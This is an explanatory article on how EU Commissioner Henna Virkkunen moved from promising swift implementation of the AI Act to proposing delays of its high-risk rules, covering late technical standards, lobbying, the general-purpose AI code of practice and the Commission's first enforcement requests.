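# Henna Virkkunen and the delay and simplification of the EU AI Act

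## Virkkunen's early commitments and the AI Act timetable she inherited

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician and, since 1 December 2024, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. Her portfolio includes the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). She took office promising to implement the Act swiftly. In November 2025 she presented a proposal to postpone some of its most demanding duties, and an amended version of the proposal became law in 2026.

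Virkkunen was born in 1972 and worked as a journalist before entering politics. She belongs to the National Coalition Party, a member of the centre-right European People's Party. From 2008 to 2014 she was a minister in the Finnish government, first for education, then for public administration and briefly for transport. She then spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she was the industry committee's rapporteur (the member who drafts its position) on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Agence Europe's *Finland’s Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* likened her new role to those of Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, who had run digital policy in the previous Commission.

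The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Under the AI Act, its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities oversee most other systems. But the Commission cannot change the Act without the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Virkkunen could therefore propose new dates for the Act, but the existing ones applied until both institutions agreed to change them.

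### The Act's original dates

The Act entered into force in August 2024, four months before Virkkunen took office, with its timetable already set in the text. It regulates AI according to risk, with few or no duties for most systems. The rest came under the rules in stages.

| Starting date | What the rules cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prohibited practices | Emotion recognition in the workplace |
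| August 2025 | General-purpose AI models | The model behind a chatbot |
| August 2026 | High-risk systems under Annex III | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs |
| August 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex I | An AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery |

The examples of prohibited and high-risk uses come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and the Act sets separate duties for such models. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit checks. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws and covers AI that forms part of a product those laws regulate, such as a medical device.

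The high-risk duties are the Act's heavy ones, and they are broadly worded. The provider of a CV-sorting program must train it on "sufficiently representative" data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for either. European standards bodies write harmonised standards to fill that gap, and a system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Without them, a provider has to devise its own tests, which the authority inspecting the product may not accept, and may have to redo the work once the standard appears. Companies therefore wanted the standards well before August 2026, to leave time for redesign and testing, but the standards were running late, which later became an argument for delay.

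### What she promised in 2024

Before Virkkunen made any commitments of her own, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked her to both implement and simplify the EU's digital rules. Von der Leyen sent each candidate for the new Commission a mission letter. In Virkkunen's, dated 17 September 2024, she asked for "timely and predictable implementation" of the digital rulebook, a phrase that became central to Virkkunen's commitments (European Commission, 2024). She also asked Virkkunen to help cut companies' reporting obligations by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Virkkunen was also to propose ways of removing overlaps between laws, prioritise guidance and standards, and assess within a year whether the growing body of digital law suited smaller companies.

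Candidates then answer written questions from the Parliament. In the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate Henna Virkkunen*, from October 2024, she applied von der Leyen's phrase to the AI Act, writing that she would "prioritise timely and predictable implementation" so that the Act could deliver both trustworthy AI and room for innovation. She promised to provide guidelines on the prohibitions and to monitor them from 2 February 2025. She wrote that there was "no time to lose" on standards, because companies operating under the Act would need them, and that she would assess how the Commission could deliver them, "preferably within the existing standardisation system". The word "preferably" left room for another route if the standards bodies failed. Her answer also means that she knew standards were the weak point in the timetable before she took the job.

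In the same answers, Virkkunen promised to simplify the digital rulebook "wherever we identify such opportunities", with particular attention to start-ups. The specific laws she named were the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms), which were scheduled for review in November 2025 and May 2026. For the AI Act, she mentioned only implementation. Press coverage suggests that the Act's dates were not yet an issue. Kroet and Armangau's *Incoming tech Commissioner wants EU to become 'AI continent'* led with her plans for computing power and did not mention when the Act's duties would begin.

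Virkkunen's hearing before the Parliament's industry and internal market committees followed on the evening of 12 November 2024. In her opening statement, she said she would ensure the Act was "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation", in a transparent and predictable way (European Parliament, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen*, 2024, verbatim record).

The most direct question about the Act's burden on companies came from Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, who wanted to know how implementation could make up for weaknesses in the legal text and make compliance easier. She also complained that Virkkunen had so far been vague about cutting bureaucracy. Virkkunen's reply was fairly concrete. On her first day she would ask her staff to list every reporting obligation in EU digital law, and with the list in hand she would see what to cut. While implementing the newer laws she would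 look for overlaps. After a year she would return to the Parliament with a "fitness check" of the digital rules, a review of whether they still serve their purpose. She added that many laws were due for revision during her term, which would be a good moment to ask whether they were too detailed. (Earlier in the evening she had given the targets for cutting reporting as 20%, and more than 30% for smaller firms, a little below the figures in von der Leyen's letter.)

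Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Virkkunen's political group, pressed her on overlaps between digital laws. Virkkunen answered that the first two areas with good possibilities for simplification were telecoms and cybersecurity, and did not include AI.

When she did discuss the AI Act, she defended it. She told members that systems which decide on jobs, places in education or bank loans must meet higher standards and be assessed before they reach the market. When Henrik Dahl, a Danish member, asked about AI in public services, she called the Act "a very good basis" and pointed to known cases of discrimination by such systems. She expected the AI Office to grow from 70 staff to 130 the following year. Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, asked her to stop what he saw as the Commission's overregulation. She replied that innovation often needs regulation, since businesses want legal certainty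 before they invest.

The hearing transcript is good evidence of what Virkkunen was willing to be held to in public, but much weaker evidence of what she privately thought of the Act. Candidates make promises at hearings to win confirmation. The political groups' coordinators assess the candidate afterwards, and the full Parliament votes on the whole Commission, so she had good reason to offer something to each side. Müller wanted less regulation, while Alexandra Geese, a German Green, welcomed her "strong commitment" to the existing laws. Both could accept the idea that swift implementation would enable innovation.

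Simplification was clearly in Virkkunen's programme from the start: it appears in the mission letter, the written answers and the hearing. Postponement appears in none of them. Nobody at the hearing asked her what she would do if the standards came late, and she never promised to defend the August 2026 date whatever happened. Still, "timely" and "predictable" are words about dates, and a company hearing them in November 2024 would reasonably have kept preparing for the dates in the law. *Hearing of Executive Vice-President-designate Henna Virkkunen* (2024), from the European Parliament's press office, also reported a commitment to "swiftly implementing the AI Act".

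### Paris, the liability directive and the first plans for cuts

The prohibitions began to apply on time in February 2025. Just over a week later, Virkkunen attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and companies hosted by France. The European Commission's notice of her programme, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025), announced an update on the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models could follow to show compliance. The notice stressed that the code would add no new obligations.

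The mood in Paris was against regulation. DW counted a single use of the words "rules" and "regulations" in von der Leyen's speech, in which she pledged to cut red tape. The US Vice-President, JD Vance, publicly warned Europe about its tech rules. Eunews (2025) reported that Virkkunen promised a "very innovation-friendly" implementation of the AI Act, which the Commission intended to achieve partly through omnibus bills that each amend several laws at once. She told Reuters that she agreed with industry that "we have too much overlapping regulation" (Gulf Times, *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*).

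In November Virkkunen had promised to look for overlaps. In Paris, before any fitness check had produced results, she said there were too many. She had already told Kokalari that lawmakers needed to consolidate what they had passed in recent years, so the change was smaller than it seems, but her open agreement with industry was new.

That same week the Commission dropped a related proposal, the AI liability directive, which it had put forward in 2022. While the AI Act aims to prevent harm, the directive would have given consumers across the EU a common way to claim compensation for harm from AI products and services. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, and IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quoted the official explanation, "No foreseeable agreement".

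Virkkunen gave other reasons for the decision. *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in an interview with the Financial Times she tied it to competitiveness and cutting bureaucracy, and that the EU denied acting under pressure from the Trump administration. UKTIN's *Europe relaxes AI regulation* quotes her from the same interview as wanting to ensure "that we are not creating more reporting obligations for our companies".

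On 9 April she had to explain the withdrawal to the Parliament's legal affairs committee. "With a directive, member states implement the rules in different ways," she said, according to *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025). A directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly and identically in all of them. Taken alone, that is a reason to propose a regulation on liability, which she was not doing. Her other reason better explained the withdrawal: "We need to fully implement the AI Act before we propose new rules". She said the Commission had already produced many digital laws and had to simplify them before presenting anything new.

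The committee was divided over the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the file, had blamed it on industry lobbying, and he insisted that a single digital market still needed liability rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, was "very puzzled" by the decision and thought the Commission should have consulted the Parliament and the Council. Hahn backed Virkkunen, arguing that product liability and national laws already gave consumers enough ways to claim. Agence Europe headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

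The directive was a proposal that had made no significant progress in more than two years, and withdrawing it changed none of the AI Act's duties or dates, so the episode is easy to overrate as evidence about the Act. Virkkunen's reasoning is more interesting. In April 2025 she was using the full implementation of the Act as an argument, which only works if the Act is going to be implemented.

By then she was also preparing to change it. In late March she had repeated to Euronews (2025) that the fitness check was coming and that small companies often had to comply with several overlapping laws. Two days later, in The Star's *EU Commission looks to cut overlap in tech directives* (2025), she said of the digital rules in general, "It's possible that we are amending some parts of them". She was thinking especially of reporting obligations.

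On 9 April, a few hours before the committee meeting on liability, Virkkunen presented the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's strategy for catching up in AI. The Commission also opened a public consultation on how to make compliance with the AI Act easier. The answers might inform legislative amendments, according to MLex's *Action plan to make Europe an ‘AI continent’ published by EU Commission* (2025). Virkkunen was more definite in front of the committee, saying that the consultation was "feeding now our simplification proposal", as quoted in CADE's *Virkkunen’s AI Act simplification initiative*, a summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv. She said that she remained committed to the Act's principles and was looking for reporting duties to cut, and that she did not see how cutting some of them would harm anyone.

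She did not name the duties. CADE suggested two candidates: monitoring a system's performance once it is on the market, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Both help regulators learn when a high-risk system has gone wrong. Frederico Oliveira da Silva of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the timing as well. He wanted legal stability and robust implementation before any revision, and said that the EU's credibility with consumers was at stake. The high-risk duties were still sixteen months away, so no company had yet had to meet the obligations the Commission was planning to trim.

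Up to that point, Virkkunen had talked about what companies would have to report, but had not suggested changing when their duties would start. But when a bill to cut reporting duties reopens the Act, the Parliament and the Council can also change its dates.

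## Her 2025 statements on delay and the pressure behind the debate

The Act's dates became a public issue on 26 May 2025, when MLex reporter Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application*, reported that the Commission was considering postponing the law, which Brussels officials call "stopping the clock". Bertuzzi cited late technical standards, growing pushback from industry, and a controversy over the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission did not deny the report. In Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025), a spokesperson said that "all options" were open in the planned simplification of digital law.

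Missing standards and political pressure were therefore both in the story from its first day, which makes it hard to separate them afterwards.

### The ministers' meeting of 6 June

Virkkunen addressed the idea eleven days later, at a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg. Poland was chairing the Council, and its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism in the public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Virkkunen replied that if standards and guidelines were late, the EU should "not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act. PYMNTS described this as the first time she had acknowledged that a delay was possible.

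She also told the ministers that the debate had "already created much uncertainty", as IAPP quoted her, and that companies were less willing to engage with the process as a result. She said industry needed legal certainty. That argument can support either side, since either a quick postponement or a quick refusal to postpone would have restored certainty. The Commission took more than five months to decide.

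The governments at the meeting wanted different things. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy minister of industry, asked for two more years. IAPP understood him to mean every part of the Act that did not yet apply, while heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that he meant only some of them. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to later deadlines because the standards were late. Spain's Óscar López supported simplification but not deregulation, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen went beyond the AI Act and called for a general moratorium on new digital rules.

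Poland's position was more cautious than its promotion of the mechanism suggests. In an interview for *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Standerski said that a delay should depend on whether the compliance tools existed, and he warned against an unconditional pause. He worried that postponement would let companies slow down their work on the standards, which their own experts help to write. He had heard some governments object that a starting date tied to the standards would never arrive, while others objected that a fixed delay of, for example, six months would leave everyone in the same position when it ended.

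Standerski thought Virkkunen had seemed open to the member states' concerns, and he called that a welcome shift in the Commission's position. Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's chief of staff, blamed the mixed signals on fighting between camps within the Commission, which he told IAPP was "heavily divided". Zenner disliked the Act's deadlines and said Voss had warned during the negotiations that they were too short. But he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to abandon its plans at the first sign of opposition.

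### The July interview and the briefing of 4 July

In an interview with Politico around 1 July, Virkkunen gave a deadline for the Commission's decision on whether to delay the high-risk rules. The Commission would decide by the end of August, and the state of the standards would influence its choice, according to Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Roccia gave the same deadline in *A view from Brussels*.

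A reporter summarised the interview more fully that Friday, 4 July, at the Commission's daily press conference, recorded in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said Virkkunen had made three claims: the standards would be ready the following month, the Commission would decide on stopping the clock that same month, and companies should have one year to comply once the standards were final. He objected that the first claim was wrong, because the standards were not due until the summer of 2026, and asked whether the Commission stood by the other two.

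The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had just given a much firmer answer to a similar question. He had said "there is no stop the clock", and no grace period or pause, because the law set the dates and the Commission's job was to enforce it. Asked about the interview, he said that he would "of course confirm" what Virkkunen had said. On the standards, he said only that the Commission did not write them and that "they will be ready when they will be ready". When the reporter asked again about a decision in August, Regnier did not give a clear yes or no.

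The two positions conflict less than they seemed to, because Regnier was describing the law in force and Virkkunen was describing a decision on whether to propose changing it. Regnier also mentioned the coming simplification bill in the same answer. Still, a company that heard only "no pause" would have thought the matter more settled than it was. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) took the statement to mean that the Commission was sticking to its timeline.

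Regnier was also responding to a letter from the day before, in which the heads of nearly 50 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". The signatories included Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, organised the campaign, according to The Decoder. The companies wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, whose rules were a month away, as well as high-risk systems. They wanted the two years both to comply and to allow "further simplification of the new rules", as Out-Law News quoted them.

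Smaller firms asked for something closer to Virkkunen's condition. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI* proposed that the high-risk rules apply no earlier than August 2027, and that enforcement wait until six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) were working. It argued that large technology companies can pay legal teams to deal with uncertainty, while small ones have to guess. By its count, only 15 of 45 standards had been published, and only eight of the 27 member states had designated the authorities that would inspect products.

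### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC write the harmonised standards for the Act through a joint committee. The dates they gave do not fit Virkkunen's forecast.

| When | Who gave the date | When the standards were due |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission, in its first request | April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Work to continue into 2026 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission, in a new request | 31 August 2025 |
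| About 1 July 2025 | Virkkunen, as the reporter summarised her interview | August 2025 |
| 23 September 2025 | The standards committee | First standards in the second half of 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | By the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The June request probably explains what she told Politico. Virkkunen had signed it herself about a week before the interview. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also records that CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" as early as September 2024, two months before her confirmation hearing. They had repeated the warning in public in Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. August 2025 was a legal deadline, and nobody who was writing the standards expected to meet it. (The committee's own slides give the new deadline as August 2026,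 which does not match the text she signed.)

The committee explained the delay to member states in a presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Delegates from more than 20 countries, including businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs, had to agree on them, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The committee had also started work before the law was final. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and later had to revise the request to match the adopted text. A finished draft still needs editing, an assessment by the Commission, a public consultation and usually a formal vote.

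In October 2025, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measures exceptional and gave the end of 2026 as the target. Several key people involved in the work opposed the departure from consensus, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). By then, the date in Virkkunen's forecast had passed almost two months earlier, and the draft on quality management was only about to go out for public consultation.

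Her other forecast was also wrong. On 29 August the Commission was still promising a decision soon (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'*). Five days later the decision had been delayed, which Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, attributed to a late strategy on AI in industry and the slow creation of national authorities. In October the expected date moved again, to November, when the decision would be part of a package of digital proposals.

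### September to November

Pressure from both sides grew in the autumn. On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave a speech in Brussels a year after his influential report on European competitiveness. He said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications", but the high-risk stage should be paused "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). Finished standards would have met Virkkunen's condition but not resolved Draghi's objection, because he doubted the rules themselves and wanted regulators to judge AI more by its effects once in use.

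The American government had been pressing the EU to go easier on technology companies since January. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American firms, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The same article reported that Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee on 22 September that an "overall moratorium" on the Act was "not on the table". This did not rule out a narrower pause. At about the same time Politico reported that the Commission was considering a pause of six or twelve months for the high-risk rules alone, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*.

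*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by MLex on 23 September, reported that Virkkunen opposed a delay and wanted to keep the original timeline, but that the standards had to be ready in time for companies to know how to comply. Her condition had not changed since June, but she now stated it second, which makes her position sound like a retreat. The condition was already not being met. The committee's slides, dated the same day, put the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the Annex III rules were due to start that August. If companies needed a full year with the finished standards, as she had reportedly told Politico, the original date was already out of reach when she endorsed it.

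That day, 31 NGOs opposed to a delay, including the digital rights network EDRi, also wrote to her. They urged the Commission to ensure the Act's "timely implementation and enforcement", according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. She had used the word "timely" herself in her confirmation answers.

Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland in July, was meanwhile asking member states whether the late standards could justify a pause. Member states were still divided, as the title of Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* indicates. Olsen had no doubt that a pause was justified. In Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, she asked "what's the point?" if companies lacked standards and could not comply. Stieffatre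 also listed Czechia, Lithuania, Portugal and Finland, Virkkunen's home country, as supporters of a pause, but on 10 October still saw "little inclination" in Virkkunen to reopen the issue.

According to the same article, participants at a round table held by the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, said that governments expecting a pause were putting off appointing their national authorities. Missing authorities were one of the reasons for considering a pause, so the expectation of delay helped create the conditions for it. Virkkunen had seen the same thing happen with companies in June.

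Two days before Stieffatre's article, Virkkunen presented the Commission's strategy for AI in industry and public services. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she called the Act "our single rulebook for AI" and announced a help desk for companies that had to follow it, but did not mention postponing the Act.

Virkkunen publicly shifted her position on 11 November at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, where she said the Commission was planning "targeted amendments" to the Act (Kroet, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). She said that the Act's next stage was due the following August, that "we don't have the [technical] standards yet", and that companies needed them a year ahead. She would not say whether the amendments included a pause, and said the Commission remained "very committed to the main principles".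 Drafts already circulating included a one-year grace period before authorities could impose fines. Michael O'Flaherty, the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe (a separate organisation from the EU), also spoke at the conference. He had no objection to joining up overlapping laws, but warned against giving in to "the very heavy tech lobby". The Commission presented its proposal on 19 November.

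### Missing standards or political pressure

If missing standards drove the decision, the delay should cover only the high-risk rules, which the standards support, and last about as long as the standards take to finish. If pressure drove it, the delay should be closer to what the companies had asked for, which was a fixed two years that also covered the rules for general-purpose models and left time to rewrite the Act. Its timing should also follow the lobbying more closely than progress on the draft standards.

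The first explanation better fits the scope of the delay. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 despite the chief executives' letter, and in June MLex understood that the Commission's internal discussions concerned only the high-risk rules. This also counts against American pressure as the main cause, because the general-purpose rules are the ones that most directly affect the large American developers. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explained that in November the Commission proposed linking the new dates to the availability of standards or other support, with fixed end dates in case these never came, rather than a blanket one-year delay.

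The length of the delay also fits Virkkunen's statement that companies needed a year. If standards were finished in the fourth quarter of 2026, that year would end in the fourth quarter of 2027. In 2026, the EU institutions agreed on 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules*. That is 16 months after the original date, while the companies wanted a delay of 24 months.

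The timing is less helpful in showing whether late standards or lobbying led to the postponement. The Commission knew of significant delays in September 2024, but nobody reported that it was considering a postponement until the following May, after months of lobbying. On the other hand, CEN and CENELEC did not say publicly until April 2025 that the work would run into 2026. The Commission's conduct after August is harder to explain by standards alone. By Virkkunen's own one-year rule, the answer on postponement was clear by September, yet the Commission waited for the member states' views and then for a wider package of digital reforms. Consulting governments was sensible because the Commission needed the Council's agreement to change the law, but it also gave everyone with an interest in the outcome more time to press for what they wanted.

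The best evidence against a purely technical explanation comes from the Commission itself. In April, Regnier said that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could build high-risk systems without them. He said in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. Late standards therefore created a real problem, especially for small firms, but the Commission had more than one way to respond. It could have kept the date and published interim guidance, or proposed new dates and left the rest of the Act alone. Its November proposal went further and also lightened other burdens on business. Pressure from governments and companies is a plausible reason, and so is Virkkunen's existing mandate to simplify.

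The Commission repeatedly denied giving in to outside pressure over the delay, Kroet reported in November. Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025) reports that on 7 November Regnier said the Commission was "hearing concerns from the industry and from our member states" and that the coming package would be the right place to address some of them. Regnier also rejected the idea that a third country could decide EU law. A government minister who asks for a later date is both a legitimate participant in EU lawmaking and a source of political pressure, so the denial leaves open whether political pressure contributed to the delay.

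The public statements and letters cannot establish the motive either. The companies' letter proves what they wanted, but not that it had any effect on the proposal that followed. Virkkunen had good reason to cite the standards whether they were her main concern or just the easiest one to defend. Minutes of internal meetings, or earlier drafts with the reasons for each change, would be better evidence. The motive would have been easiest to test if the standards had arrived on time in August 2025 and Draghi and the companies had still asked for a pause.

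## The code of practice and enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as the original law provided, although the chief executives had asked for a pause. Because there was almost no time left by July to change the law, keeping that date is weaker evidence of the Commission's intentions than what it did with the rules once they applied.

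Since that date, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models already on the market have until August 2027. Some models also carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning they are so capable that a failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these obligations, so the code of practice provides it.

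### Drafting the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The AI Office organised the work, which began in autumn 2024, before Virkkunen took office. About 1,000 participants, including developers, publishers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts, the last published in March 2025.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the experts missed it by ten weeks. IAPP attributed the delay to arguments over the code's contents. Developers complained that the drafts went further than the Act, while rights holders found the copyright commitments too weak. In March, members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. The US government wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the draft.

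In early July the Commission was still considering whether to delay the code's implementation until the end of 2025, according to IAPP, although Virkkunen expected the code to be finished before August. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

Virkkunen had just told Politico that companies needed a year with finished standards before the high-risk rules applied. Developers of general-purpose models had about three weeks with the finished code of practice before their own rules applied. But under the Act, the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. This gave them a little over a year between the final text and the first possible penalty, roughly the time Virkkunen wanted for companies under the high-risk rules.

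### What signatories agree to do

The code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form describing the model, including how it was trained and how much energy the training used. The provider keeps the form up to date, gives the relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and supplies the rest to the AI Office on request. Under the copyright chapter, signatories agree not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data from the web, to respect machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site, and to avoid sites known for piracy. They also agree to take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and to name a contact for complaints.

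The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The provider then works through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that sets out how it will test its models, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do as a model approaches that limit. The AI Office receives a copy.
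2. For each model, it looks for systemic risks. It must always consider four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. In most cases, outside evaluators must test the model too.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, such as filtering the training data or restricting who can use the model, and assesses the risk again before going ahead.
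5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, with the test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.
6. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model may have been involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
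|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers choose their own risk limits and do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office reads their reports critically and objects to poor reasoning.

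### Who signed

When the Commission published the code, Virkkunen invited every provider to sign it, saying this would give them "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" with the Act. She also stressed that the companies had helped design the code.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the time the duties began, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Only weeks earlier, Mistral had signed the letter asking for a pause. Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. None of the large Chinese developers signed.

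Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the law. Meta must show by other means that it meets the same duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned in 2025 that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

### The year without fines

For the first year, the Commission relied on cooperation. It said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, called supervision in this period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He saw it first-hand, but from the companies' side.

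Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about AI hacking, members of the Parliament asked Virkkunen whether the Commission had the technical capacity to supervise such systems. She told them that from August developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

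The Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explained in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it can now demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

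### The first requests for information

The Commission used the mildest of these powers within about three weeks. Sources date the first requests to either 24 August or 1 September. Mätzler gives the earlier date, which fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The Commission then confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Reports that the requests were sent on 1 September probably give the date of this announcement instead.

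The questions covered safety and copyright. On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after public release. On copyright, the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain their compliance, choosing those that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

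It is less clear which providers received the safety questions. In August Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. But in October Virkkunen named both, along with several Chinese companies, in an interview with the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies, according to a report from the German agency dpa in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The two companies may have received their requests in a later round.

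The requests show, as Virkkunen's speeches could not, that the Commission had its questions ready almost as soon as it could legally insist on answers. It sent some of them to leading American companies, which carried some political risk because President Trump had threatened tariffs over European technology rules a year earlier.

The requests for information are still weak evidence of strict enforcement. A request helps the Commission find out whether a company has broken the rules, but it doesn't change the model. The first ones went largely to companies that had not been talking to the AI Office, so receiving one more likely reflects a company's lack of contact than its safety record. Euractiv explained that if a company does not answer, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine the company for not responding. In mid-October, Bot Mutiny noted that Euronews had reported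 no finding of a violation by OpenAI or Anthropic. An order to change a model, or a fine for poor safety work, would be much better evidence.

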